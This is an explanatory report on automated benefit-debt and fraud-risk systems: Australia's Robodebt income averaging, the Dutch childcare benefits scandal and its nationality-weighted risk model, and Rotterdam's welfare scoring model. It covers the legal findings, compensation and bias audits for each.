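Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients using a calculation that the law did not allow. Like MiDAS in Michigan, the scheme averaged people's earnings over periods when their actual earnings varied. By 2017, members of an independent tribunal were cancelling these debts on appeal. The department that ran the scheme complied with each ruling but kept using the same calculation for everyone else until late 2019.

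The fullest account of the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the overview from the commission's report. All sums are in Australian dollars.

### How $13,000 in wages became a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that someone who earns little or nothing in a given fortnight gets help at that time. Tax records are less precise and often give only a total for the year. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, compared the two:

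1. DHS took the income that employers had reported to the tax office and compared it with what the person had declared while on benefits.
2. If the figures differed, DHS sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
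4. If the average was more than the person could earn in a fortnight without losing benefit, DHS recorded an overpayment and set about recovering it. It could cut current benefits, send debt collectors or take tax refunds.

Suppose a woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and correctly declares no income. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $13,000 over the remaining 13 fortnights, or $1,000 in each. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns $500 to every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing.

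If the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (invented figures), the rest of the calculation is:

benefit due on the averaged income = 500 − 0.5 × (500 − 100) = $300

apparent overpayment = (500 − 300) × 13 = $2,600

With the scheme's 10% penalty, she would get a bill for $2,860 although she owes nothing. If her employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the software would have assigned $1,000 only to each fortnight she worked and found no debt. But employers only had to report the financial year in which the work took place.

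Robodebt matched data and then averaged earnings, without using machine learning. Some matches were wrong, such as when the software failed to recognize an employer's name and counted the same earnings twice. Averaging could create a false debt even when the match was correct.

### More cases and fewer checks

DHS had matched tax records for years before Robodebt. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, made the employer supply more detailed pay records. Officers rarely averaged income, and usually did so only when the recipient agreed that the result matched their earnings.

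Under Robodebt, DHS planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, more than 14 times as many per year as before. In effect, it lowered its threshold for flagging a case, which normally lowers precision, while removing most of the human review. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. The commission thought this unrealistic, because a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment and the old reviews had probably already found most of the money.

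DHS now treated the employer's figure as correct unless the recipient could disprove it. Sometimes the recipient had left the job five years earlier, and the DHS website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. DHS also left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online.

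Replying could make things worse. Some people logged on and confirmed their employer's total because it was right for the year, but nobody had warned them that DHS would then average it.

In 2015 pilots, about 60% of people did not respond to DHS. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. DHS therefore had good reason to expect that it would usually use averaging, though it later defended the method as a "last resort". By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

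DHS also knew that averaging rarely gave the right amount. In 2014, its own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount calculated by hand, according to a summary of the commission's report in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, so this doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing.

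DHS publicly said that about 80% of its initial letters from the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, which DHS denied. The critics' figure was too low, because it counted every debt as correct, including those that existed only because DHS had averaged someone's income.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in early 2016 and wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services (DHS), in January 2017. By then newspapers were publishing many stories about wrong debts. The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, had DHS add a manual step before an averaged debt was calculated. This put a human back in the process but did not solve the problem, because the official could still raise a debt from an average. By July 2017, Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families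 saw the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

### Legal advice that the departments did not follow

DHS ran the scheme, but the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for benefits policy and law. In late 2014, DSS lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a brief noting that the law would therefore have to change. Parliament would have had to retrospectively rewrite the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the commission thought this would have met strong opposition.

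By early March, DHS had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that said no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it stated falsely that nothing would change in how DHS assessed income. Cabinet approved the scheme. Lawyers continued to give advice:

| Date | Adviser | Advice on averaging | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS lawyers | May be inconsistent with the law | DHS left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal |
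| Early 2017 | A DSS lawyer | Allowed "as a last resort" (cited no statute or case) | DSS gave this advice to the Ombudsman |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | Not permitted | DSS left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor | No statutory basis for the debt in the Masterton case | DHS recalculated that debt as zero and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | Cannot prove a debt without evidence of steady income | The government settled the Amato case |
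| May 2020 | Solicitor-General | The government would lose a claim for the money it had collected | The government announced refunds |

DHS itself had obtained no legal advice on the scheme's use of averaging when its acting secretary asked for some in January 2017. The commission found that Campbell told staff to stop working on the request because she feared the Ombudsman would learn that the scheme was unlawful.

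The scheme should have ended on Clayton Utz's advice, more than a year before it actually did. The commission recommended that DSS either finalize draft advice within three months or record why it had not. This rule is modest, but officials may find it harder to ignore such advice if they must write down why they are leaving it unfinished.

### What happened when people won their appeals

A person with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where a member would look at all the evidence afresh and make the decision again in the agency's place. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that this kind of review is cheaper and quicker than going to court, and that most people do it without a lawyer. Appealing was still difficult for Robodebt recipients because their debt notices did not show how DHS had calculated the debt.

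Tribunal members set aside several people's debts on appeal because average income is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and so cannot prove that DHS overpaid them. Terry Carney, a University of Sydney professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled against the government five times. He told the commission that he then lost his tribunal job, according to The New Daily (2024).

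A tribunal decision binds the agency only in the case it decides. DHS did what each ruling required, such as obtaining other evidence of the person's income, and otherwise ignored it. However, the law required the head of DSS to apply policy with "due regard" to relevant tribunal decisions. The two departments had also agreed that DHS would refer a ruling to DSS if it raised an important legal question or was likely to attract media attention. DSS could then consider an appeal to the tribunal's second tier.

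The Robodebt rulings met these criteria. But the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, while an appeal to the second tier would have made the arguments public, according to The Canberra Times's report on the commission's findings. Because DHS accepted its losses instead of appealing, other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn that the same argument had already won.

This approach benefits an agency financially even if it loses every appeal. Suppose 100,000 people receive unlawful debts of $2,000 and 500 of them appeal and win. The agency gives up $1 million and can still collect $199 million. Appeals restrain it only if a loss in one case affects the others, or if very many people appeal.

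Disorganization probably explains some of this. Neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions and passing important ones to senior staff. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at DHS, admitted that she had never read an important 2017 ruling that the debts could not be legally enforced, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). But other staff had noticed the pattern. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme lists among its exhibits a message about a third debt set aside by the tribunal, with "now there's a fourth!" added.

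DSS took little interest until mid-2018, when DHS referred to it a tribunal ruling that averaging was unlawful. The tribunal member had relied on an article by Carney. Together, the ruling and the article prompted DSS to seek legal advice from Clayton Utz, which it then left in draft.

### How the departments misled the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about government agencies and can also start inquiries without a complaint. It began investigating Robodebt in early 2017 and considered whether the scheme was legal. DSS gave the Ombudsman the new legal advice supporting averaging but not the 2014 advice against it.

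When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 document and said the legal concern had been resolved because DHS had since changed the process to let people correct the employer's figures. The commission found that this was untrue, because the proposal had always included that opportunity. The explanation also made little sense, because letting people disprove an average does not make the average evidence.

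The Ombudsman chose not to question the legality of averaging in its April 2017 report, to which DHS staff contributed heavily. The report criticized technical problems but concluded that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information. Ministers and officials then cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2018 the Ombudsman raised the legal question again, but DHS persuaded it to leave the matter out of its next report.

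The departments were mainly to blame for this, though the Ombudsman had read the 2014 advice and could have reported that the question was unsettled. Instead, the investigation made the scheme harder to challenge. The commission recommended that agencies have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman log its communications with them during investigations it starts itself.

### The Federal Court cases

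Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, DHS used other evidence to recalculate the debt as zero instead of defending averaging, hoping to end the case without a ruling on the method.

Deanna Amato brought the second case over a debt of about $2,500. After the Solicitor-General's advice, the government conceded that the debt was unlawful because it relied on averaging, as The Guardian's *Government admits robodebt was unlawful as it settles legal challenge* (2019) reports. With both sides' consent, the court declared that averaged tax data could not establish that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from such data. No judge had to rule on a contested argument about averaging, but unlike the tribunal's rulings, the declaration was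 public and could not be treated as applying to only one person.

In 2020, the government agreed to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. According to the commission, this meant refunding $746 million to about 381,000 people and writing off debts totaling $1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, gives a similar total of $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and its total includes the money collected. Adding the commission's two figures would therefore probably count some money twice.

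Some of these people had been overpaid, but DHS never established the correct amounts, so nobody knows how many, and the scheme's precision cannot be calculated. The debts lacked a lawful basis even for people who had been overpaid.

### Compensation

A group of recipients began a class action on the day the government announced the change. The government settled it in November 2020, and group members received about $112 million in 2022, on top of their refunds. The Royal Commission then revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigations into the scheme. The recipients' law firm, Gordon Legal, appealed against the settlement in September 2024 to seek more compensation.

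In 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, as Attorney-General Rowland announced in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. The Federal Court approved the payment on 23 June 2026. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people had registered, so the settlement averages $3,800 per person. Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia, as DHS is now called.

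Eligible people who did not register by May 2026 get nothing from the new settlement. Services Australia notified them by mail, email, text message or online inbox. People had missed the original letters sent through some of these same channels. Around 450,000 people are thought to have been affected, although not all were eligible.

Garbutt-Young puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it is money the government had no right to claim.

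### Consequences for officials

Holmes put referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter. She referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), including Campbell and Morrison, who had since been prime minister. The NACC at first declined to investigate because it thought the Royal Commission had already covered the issues. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, the NACC's inspector examined that decision after hundreds of complaints and found it flawed because the NACC's commissioner had a conflict of interest with one of the six.

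The NACC began a new investigation in April 2025. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) finds that two former senior officials engaged in corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of DHS intentionally misled DSS while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson of DSS intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because the key admissions they made in its investigation would be inadmissible in a criminal court, and the remaining evidence was too weak.

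These findings are narrower than the Royal Commission's. Holmes concluded that Campbell knew the proposal would mislead Cabinet and stayed silent, and that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry. The NACC had to decide whether each person's conduct was corrupt under its own legislation, and official conduct can be very bad without meeting that definition.

Federal police, the public service commission and department heads had also investigated people named in the sealed chapter. The government published the chapter once all these investigations had finished, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). Centrelink had taken $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". The Royal Commission had also recommended changing the law to allow disciplinary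 findings against former officials, since resignation or retirement can otherwise prevent such findings.

### Reforms since the Royal Commission

The Australian Government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 of the commission's numbered recommendations. The count excludes the commission's closing recommendation, which would end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents. This omission matters because the misleading proposal was a Cabinet document.

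On automated decisions, the commission wanted the government to:

- consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services, with a clear route to review;
- explain on departments' websites, in plain language, where they use automated decisions and how the process works;
- make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts;
- consider creating or expanding a body to monitor and audit these systems.

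The first and last of these asked the government only to "consider" acting, so accepting them committed it to very little.

The appeals system has changed more. In October 2024, the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, with new powers to escalate important cases. The government has also brought back the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body whose *Social Security Issues Paper* covers benefit appeals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission said it made no recommendations because the government had already implemented the Robodebt royal commission's reforms to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

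Agencies may still not be learning from the tribunal cases they lose. In 2024 the Ombudsman examined four agencies, including Services Australia, and found that most had no agency-wide approach to improving decisions after tribunal cases. Staff often treated appeals as a matter for in-house lawyers. The Ombudsman recommended quarterly reports to senior executives on how often the tribunal overturned decisions and why, including cases that the agency settled before a ruling.

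In August 2024, the tribunal issued a ruling known as FTXB on income apportionment, another method of assigning earnings to benefit fortnights. The ruling cast doubt on how DSS was recalculating affected debts. Two months later, DSS announced that it would follow its own reading of the law instead. As during Robodebt, it declined to apply a tribunal's reasoning to other people's debts, but it was more open this time, since the public could read both the ruling and the refusal.

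### Machine learning at Services Australia

Services Australia now uses machine learning to look for fraud in claims for disaster recovery payments. A model trained on labeled examples flags claims that show patterns associated with fraud. Flagged claims are not paid automatically, and a fraud analyst investigates them. The model does not decide the claim or whether fraud has occurred, according to Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence*. The process keeps the human check that Robodebt removed, but a wrong flag can still delay money for someone who has just been through a disaster.

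In 2025, officials told a Senate committee that the agency had also tested machine learning to detect identity thieves who redirect people's payments. iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases* reports that the technology was a "long, long way" from being ready for use. Information Age (2025) reports that an earlier machine-learning tool, built in 2014 and since discontinued, searched ten years of records for demographic characteristics associated with overpayment.

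Another pilot sorted a backlog of potential debts by predicting which ones staff would close with no debt owed, about 7% of the total. Managers gave these cases to junior staff because they were among the easiest to resolve, according to Information Age. This poses fairly little risk to the people in those cases, since a reviewer who trusts the prediction too much will tend to clear them. The greater risk is to people in the other 93%, if reviewers start to assume that their debts must be real.

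## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Unlike Michigan and Australia, the Netherlands used machine learning to check the benefit claims at the center of its scandal. From 2013 to 2019, officials used a model to select which childcare benefit applications to examine, and for most of that time the model included lack of Dutch nationality as a risk indicator. During those years and for some time before, the tax authority also wrongly ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefit and treated many of them as fraudsters. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

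The model discriminated, but official figures suggest that it selected only a minority of the victims. Officials also kept a secret list of suspected fraudsters, demanded full repayment for small mistakes, and investigated parents as a group because they used the same childcare agency. Many accounts nevertheless blame the model for most of the harm. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes tens of thousands of false fraud accusations to the model, and the Rainforest Journalism Fund calls the affair a "machine learning scandal".

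### Full repayment for a small fault

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for childcare, and the poorest parents get the largest share back. Toeslagen, then the benefits arm of the tax authority, paid it in advance and settled the final amount later.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 90% of it (invented figures). She receives €9,000 and has to pay the other €1,000 herself, but she pays only €900. Toeslagen would demand that she repay all €9,000. If she were instead entitled to 90% of the €9,900 she can show was spent, she would be due €8,910 and would have to repay €90.

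Officials applied the law this strictly until October 2019, according to the junior finance minister's letter to parliament of 8 December 2021 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*). A missing document could have the same effect as a missing payment.

Parents who could not pay at once could ask for a repayment plan based on what they could afford. Toeslagen refused if it had labeled them as acting with "intent or gross negligence". In some periods it applied that label to any debt above a certain amount, so it treated the very large debts that the all-or-nothing rule produced as evidence of bad faith. Some families had to live on less than the official subsistence minimum.

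Appeals rarely helped, because the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the country's highest court for benefit cases, agreed with Toeslagen. It held that, under the legislation, a parent who could not prove she had paid all her childcare costs was entitled to nothing, and that Toeslagen had to recover the full sum regardless of the effect on the family. Unlike Robodebt's critics, Dutch parents had no favorable rulings to cite.

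The court changed its position on both points on 23 October 2019. It allowed benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid, and it let Toeslagen recover less than the full amount when full recovery would be disproportionate. In a November 2021 review of its own rulings, the court acknowledged that it had kept to its strict approach for too long, and its chairman apologized. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, concludes that administrative judges knew about distressing cases and ignored them.

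### Investigating all of an agency's customers

From 2013, a team known as CAF looked for intermediaries, such as childcare agencies, that it suspected of helping people misuse benefits. It queried databases to find the parents who used a suspect agency, and Toeslagen could then check them all manually. The team also searched by nationality. These were hand-written queries followed by human decisions, with no machine learning.

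Dulce Gonçalves Tavares told the inquiry that her benefits had stopped at once, without a call or an explanation. She later read in her file how staff had discussed the parents at her daycare. As she recalled it, the attitude was to punish them, show no mercy and set everything to zero.

In its December 2021 letter, the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that CAF investigations had not used the model. It had to correct this four months later, because a screening team that helped start CAF investigations had been adding the model's risk scores to its assessments. According to the Tweede Kamer, the scores added information to tips that had already come in and were not used to select cases. Even so, a high score could add to the suspicion against a group of parents.

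### The fraud list

The tax authority also kept a register of fraud tips and information requests, known by its Dutch initials, FSV. Between November 2013 and February 2020, it held data on at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses. It covered all kinds of tax as well as benefits, so most of these people had nothing to do with childcare.

About half of the benefit recipients on the register were also on a separate watch list, and the ministry could not explain why some were and others were not. Officials manually checked every application or change from a person on the watch list, often for years. Being on either list did not by itself lose anyone money, but each new check exposed the family to the all-or-nothing rule again. People who did not know they were on a list could not ask to be removed.

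Staff used cases from the register's predecessor to train the first version of the model in 2013, and they later added the results of checks on people from the watch list. The training data therefore came partly from people whom officials already suspected.

### How the model scored applications

The consulting firm Deloitte was already designing the model when, on 21 April 2013, a television program exposed benefit fraud by people from Bulgaria. Four days later, tax officials decided to speed up the work. Staff and consultants developed, tested and launched the model from 27 to 30 April, without anyone first assessing its effect on privacy.

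An earlier *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), of 26 November, describes how it worked:

1. Experienced staff proposed indicators, such as income, number of children, hours of childcare, and distance between home and daycare.
2. The software compared thousands of past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It gave each indicator a weight and a cut-off, such as a distance of 10 kilometers.
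3. Every month, before payments went out, it gave each new or changed application a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2.
4. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, as many as they had staff for.

The indicators worked in combination, so nobody can say how much any one of them added to a particular score. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and not being one raised the risk score. Dutch nationals who also held a second nationality counted as Dutch. Another indicator was how long the applicant had had a citizen number. Immigrants get their number on arrival, so an adult with a new one has probably arrived recently, and the model could still have picked out recent immigrants without the nationality indicator.

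The ministry later compared the people whom the model selected in 2015–2019 with everyone who received childcare benefit, in *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*:

| | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Not Dutch nationals | 21% | 4% |
| Have a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Median age of citizen number | 2 years | 28 years |

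The ministry attributes part of this to people with low incomes getting the largest benefits and so risking the largest repayments. That is a fair point about income, but it doesn't justify using nationality, since foreigners with a valid residence permit have the same right to the benefit.

The predictive value of the indicators is still disputed. The Ministerie van Financiën maintains that staff tested them in 2013 and kept only those that had predictive value. The Tweede Kamer found no statistical basis for using them to detect fraud. Both could be right, because an indicator can predict which applications officials will reject without predicting which applicants commit fraud. The nationality indicator lost its predictive value as the model received more examples of correct applications by foreigners, and staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. The early examples may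 have been unrepresentative, though the ministry suggests that better help for foreign applicants also reduced their mistakes.

The inquiry could not settle the matter by rerunning the model because the ministry supplied only two sets of training data and no results. According to DG Toeslagen (2025), members of parliament were still asking in January 2025 for a last attempt to reconstruct how it came about.

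### What the reviewers were told

The model passed each selected case to an official rather than deciding the claim. The official received only the applicant's citizen number and did not know the score or why the case had been selected.

Hiding the score from reviewers kept them from simply deferring to it, but it also meant that nobody checked the flag itself. Some reviewers might have objected if they had known that a case was flagged largely because the applicant was foreign and had a new citizen number. Instead, they compared the application with the legal requirements and asked for documents.

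From 2014 to 2019, Toeslagen requested documents in 18,306 of the 26,054 childcare cases that the model selected and received none in response to 7,946 of those requests, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. The law required officials to send a reminder before stopping a benefit for lack of a full reply, but in 6,699 cases they stopped it without sending one. Toeslagen also lost documents that parents had sent.

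These outcomes went back into the model as examples of correct and incorrect applications, so a missed letter could count as a mistake. Staff added some randomly selected applications over the years, which should have helped. But Deloitte warned in 2016 that Toeslagen was not retraining the model regularly and did not properly understand its scores, although other teams increasingly relied on them. Toeslagen also used the scores to help choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies, and agreed to supply indicators based on them to SyRI, a government data-linking system that a court stopped in 2020.

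### How much of the harm came from the model

The checks on the model's childcare selections ended as follows:

| Result | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 39% |
| Benefit reduced | 24% |
| No change | 30% |
| Benefit increased | 7% |

If every stopped or reduced benefit counts as a correct flag, the model's precision was 63%. This figure measures error poorly and does not measure fraud, because it includes parents who never saw a letter and parents who lost their entire benefit over a small fault. The ministry's figures also include no control sample for comparison.

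About 6% of the selections led to a formal objection. In a sample of 600 selections, 67 parents objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. As in Michigan, the small number of challenges did not mean that the decisions were sound.

The sample comes from *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study in which Toeslagen compared the model's selections with 600 cases that a simple rule had selected because the benefit was high. Officials treated both groups about equally harshly. The researchers had chosen some parents because they were recognized victims. Among the others, the compensation office had recognized 146 of 500 parents as victims in the model's group and 145 of 500 in the comparison group. Officials rarely sent reminders in either group, but did so more often in the model's group.

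This is good evidence that the worst damage came from the checks and the repayment rule, regardless of how a family was selected. It does not show that the selection was fair, a question the researchers deliberately left out. The rule they used for comparison also tended to select poor families, because those families receive the largest benefits.

Of the 20,022 childcare applicants the model selected, the government had recognized 4,451 as victims by January 2024. That is about a tenth of the 43,753 parents it had recognized by the end of 2025. The true share of recognized parents whom the model selected is probably somewhat higher, because the government has recognized more parents since January 2024 and the data leave out the model's first year. However, some of the 4,451 may have suffered mainly from another investigation.

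The model can fairly be blamed for selecting foreigners and single parents for a harsh procedure more often than others. It also harmed people whose applications were correct. New applicants waited a month or more for their first payment while officials checked their applications, and the ministry accepts that this could put them in financial difficulty. Under a milder repayment rule, though, a wrong flag would have meant a delay and some paperwork for most families, rather than losing a year's benefit.

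### How many people it affected

Published totals differ because they count different things:

| Period or date | Number | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 232 families | Customers of one childcare agency, in an ombudsman's report |
| 2014–2019 | 20,022 people | Childcare applicants selected by the model, harmed or not |
| End of 2025 | 69,577 parents | Applicants for compensation |
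| End of 2025 | 43,753 parents | Recognized victims |
| End of 2025 | 122,715 children | Children known to the compensation office under its scheme for victims' families |

A recognized victim is a parent for whom the compensation office found that Toeslagen had been biased, applied the rules too harshly or unfairly alleged intent or gross negligence. This group is broader than the parents accused of fraud. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's figure of more than 20,000 wrongly accused families is similar to the number of people the model selected, but fewer than a quarter of the people selected were recognized victims in January 2024.

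### How the scandal came out

The first warning about the nationality indicator came in 2013, the year the model started, when the deputy national ombudsman questioned its use. After hearing Toeslagen's explanation, the deputy ombudsman concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. Toeslagen kept the indicator for another five years.

In August 2017, the national ombudsman reported that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families who used one childcare agency in Eindhoven. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, had been fighting the agency's case for years. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at Toeslagen, had advised in March 2017 that the parents be compensated, but managers did not follow her advice. From 2018, the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported the story in detail, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske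 Leijten, kept asking questions that the government answered late or incompletely.

The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published its findings under the title *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. An election was already due that March, and Mark Rutte remained prime minister after it.

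The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021 for three unlawful uses of nationality. Toeslagen had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationality and used nationality both in the model and in searches for organized fraud. The authority set aside its usual limit of €1 million per breach because the violations were so serious, according to Out-Law News' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*. In 2022 it imposed another €3.7 million in fines over the fraud list. Taxpayers bear the cost of fines on a ministry, so the main value of these fines was probably the public finding that the government had discriminated.

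The 2024 inquiry found that parliament had passed bad laws and then failed to fix them, and that politicians and journalists had both pushed for a tougher line on fraud. The committee focused more on causes than on culprits, though it insisted that individual choices had led to each event. It also warned that the same thing could happen again.

Toeslagen stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to handle complaints and objections. It abandoned the model permanently in July 2020 because the model did not comply with data protection law. By late 2024 it was testing a new selection model for rent benefit, along with an assessment of its effect on human rights. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the data protection authority found "very little has changed" in how government agencies use algorithms.

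### Compensation

Parents could apply for compensation until the end of 2023. An office within Toeslagen first did a quick check and then a full assessment, in which a caseworker went through each year of benefit and recorded the parent's account. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), parents get material damages of 25% of the amount they lost, plus €500 for every half-year from the first bad news until the decision. Every recognized victim receives at least €30,000. The average payment was €40,418 by the end of 2025, and about three in five received no more than the minimum.

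The scheme also pays children up to €10,000 and former partners €10,000, and it helps families with debts. Its budget for 2020–2028 is €11.3 billion. Initial payments to the parents account for about €1.8 billion of that, and the rest covers the other payments, further damages, support and administration.

Assessing parents' applications has been slow. By April 2021, more than 31,000 parents had applied, and the office had completed 1,607 full assessments. It took until the end of 2025 to finish nearly all the full assessments. The quick check was also unreliable. The office later recognized about 14,740 parents whom it had not accepted at that stage, a third of all recognized victims. Another 5,286 applicants gave up after being turned down at the quick check, and some of them may have been victims too.

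At the end of 2025, about 8,700 objections were still open. The ministry hoped to resolve the objections to full assessments by the end of 2026. Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment can claim more, including through MijnHerstel, a new route that opened in December 2025. Sandra Palmen, the lawyer whose advice Toeslagen had not followed in 2017, was the minister in charge of the scheme when the ministry published these figures.

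By summer 2026, some critics were arguing that the scheme might be too generous. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (3 July 2026) acknowledges questions from parliament after a Council of State ruling and reports in the newspaper NRC of possible overcompensation. A high minimum makes some overcompensation likely, since a parent with a small loss receives the same €30,000 as one with a much larger loss, but it lets the office pay victims without first calculating each loss exactly.

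## Rotterdam and Amsterdam: two welfare models examined from outside

The parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal could not rerun the model that had selected parents for checks. Rotterdam and Amsterdam built their own models to look for errors and fraud in welfare, and journalists, including the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, were able to test both. Rotterdam used its model for about four years, although it was little better than random selection. Amsterdam tried hard to build a fairer model but abandoned it after a short trial on real applicants.

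### How Rotterdam chose whom to investigate

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people and investigates some of them every year. In 2017 it began choosing many of the people to investigate with a machine-learning model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. Like the American food benefits model, it consisted of gradient-boosted decision trees. It had 500 trees, each with up to nine questions, and gave every recipient a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked recipients by score and investigated those at the top, about 1,000 people in an average year.

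The score drew on 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighborhood, relationships and knowledge of Dutch. Caseworkers' subjective judgments supplied 54 of them, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article from the joint investigation with WIRED. One input recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect on the score as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model would use their notes.

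The training data covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated, about half of whom had broken the rules. The labels did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. The city had picked some of these people at random and others through anonymous tips or themed checks, such as checks on all the men in one postal code. If most tips were about women, and tips uncovered more violations than random checks, the model could wrongly learn that women are riskier.

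The random checks gave Rotterdam a control sample, in which about 21% of people had broken some rule. The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means 50% more violations found, investigating 1,000 people chosen by the model would uncover about 315 violations instead of 210, and the other 685 people would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing".

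The 105 extra hits are worth something, but the gain looks small next to what an investigation could involve. Some people only had to send in documents, while others had investigators in their homes, reportedly going through the laundry and counting toothbrushes.

### What raised a score

Rotterdam gave the journalists the model but withheld the training data for privacy reasons. It then accidentally included the data in the code behind charts it sent them. The journalists used the data for two tests. In the first, they compared the scores of groups such as men and women. In the second, they made two copies of the data, marked everyone in one copy as a man and everyone in the other as a woman, and scored both. The second test isolates the effect of a single trait because nothing else changes.

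When the journalists changed the data so that everyone had poor Dutch, the model put 2.2 times as many people in the high-risk group as when everyone had good Dutch. It was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men, and more than twice as likely to flag people with money problems as people without them. Parents were about twice as likely to be flagged as people without children. But changing the data to make everyone a parent of one child had only a small effect, so most of that gap came from other factors associated with parenthood, such as past relationships.

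Age affected the scores most, and younger people got higher ones. Yet only 52 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880.

These effects can add up. The journalists started with a typical 30-year-old man and changed his details one at a time. A higher rank means a higher risk, and everyone above about 27,000 could face an investigation:

| Change | Places moved | New rank |
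|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16,815 |
| Is a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
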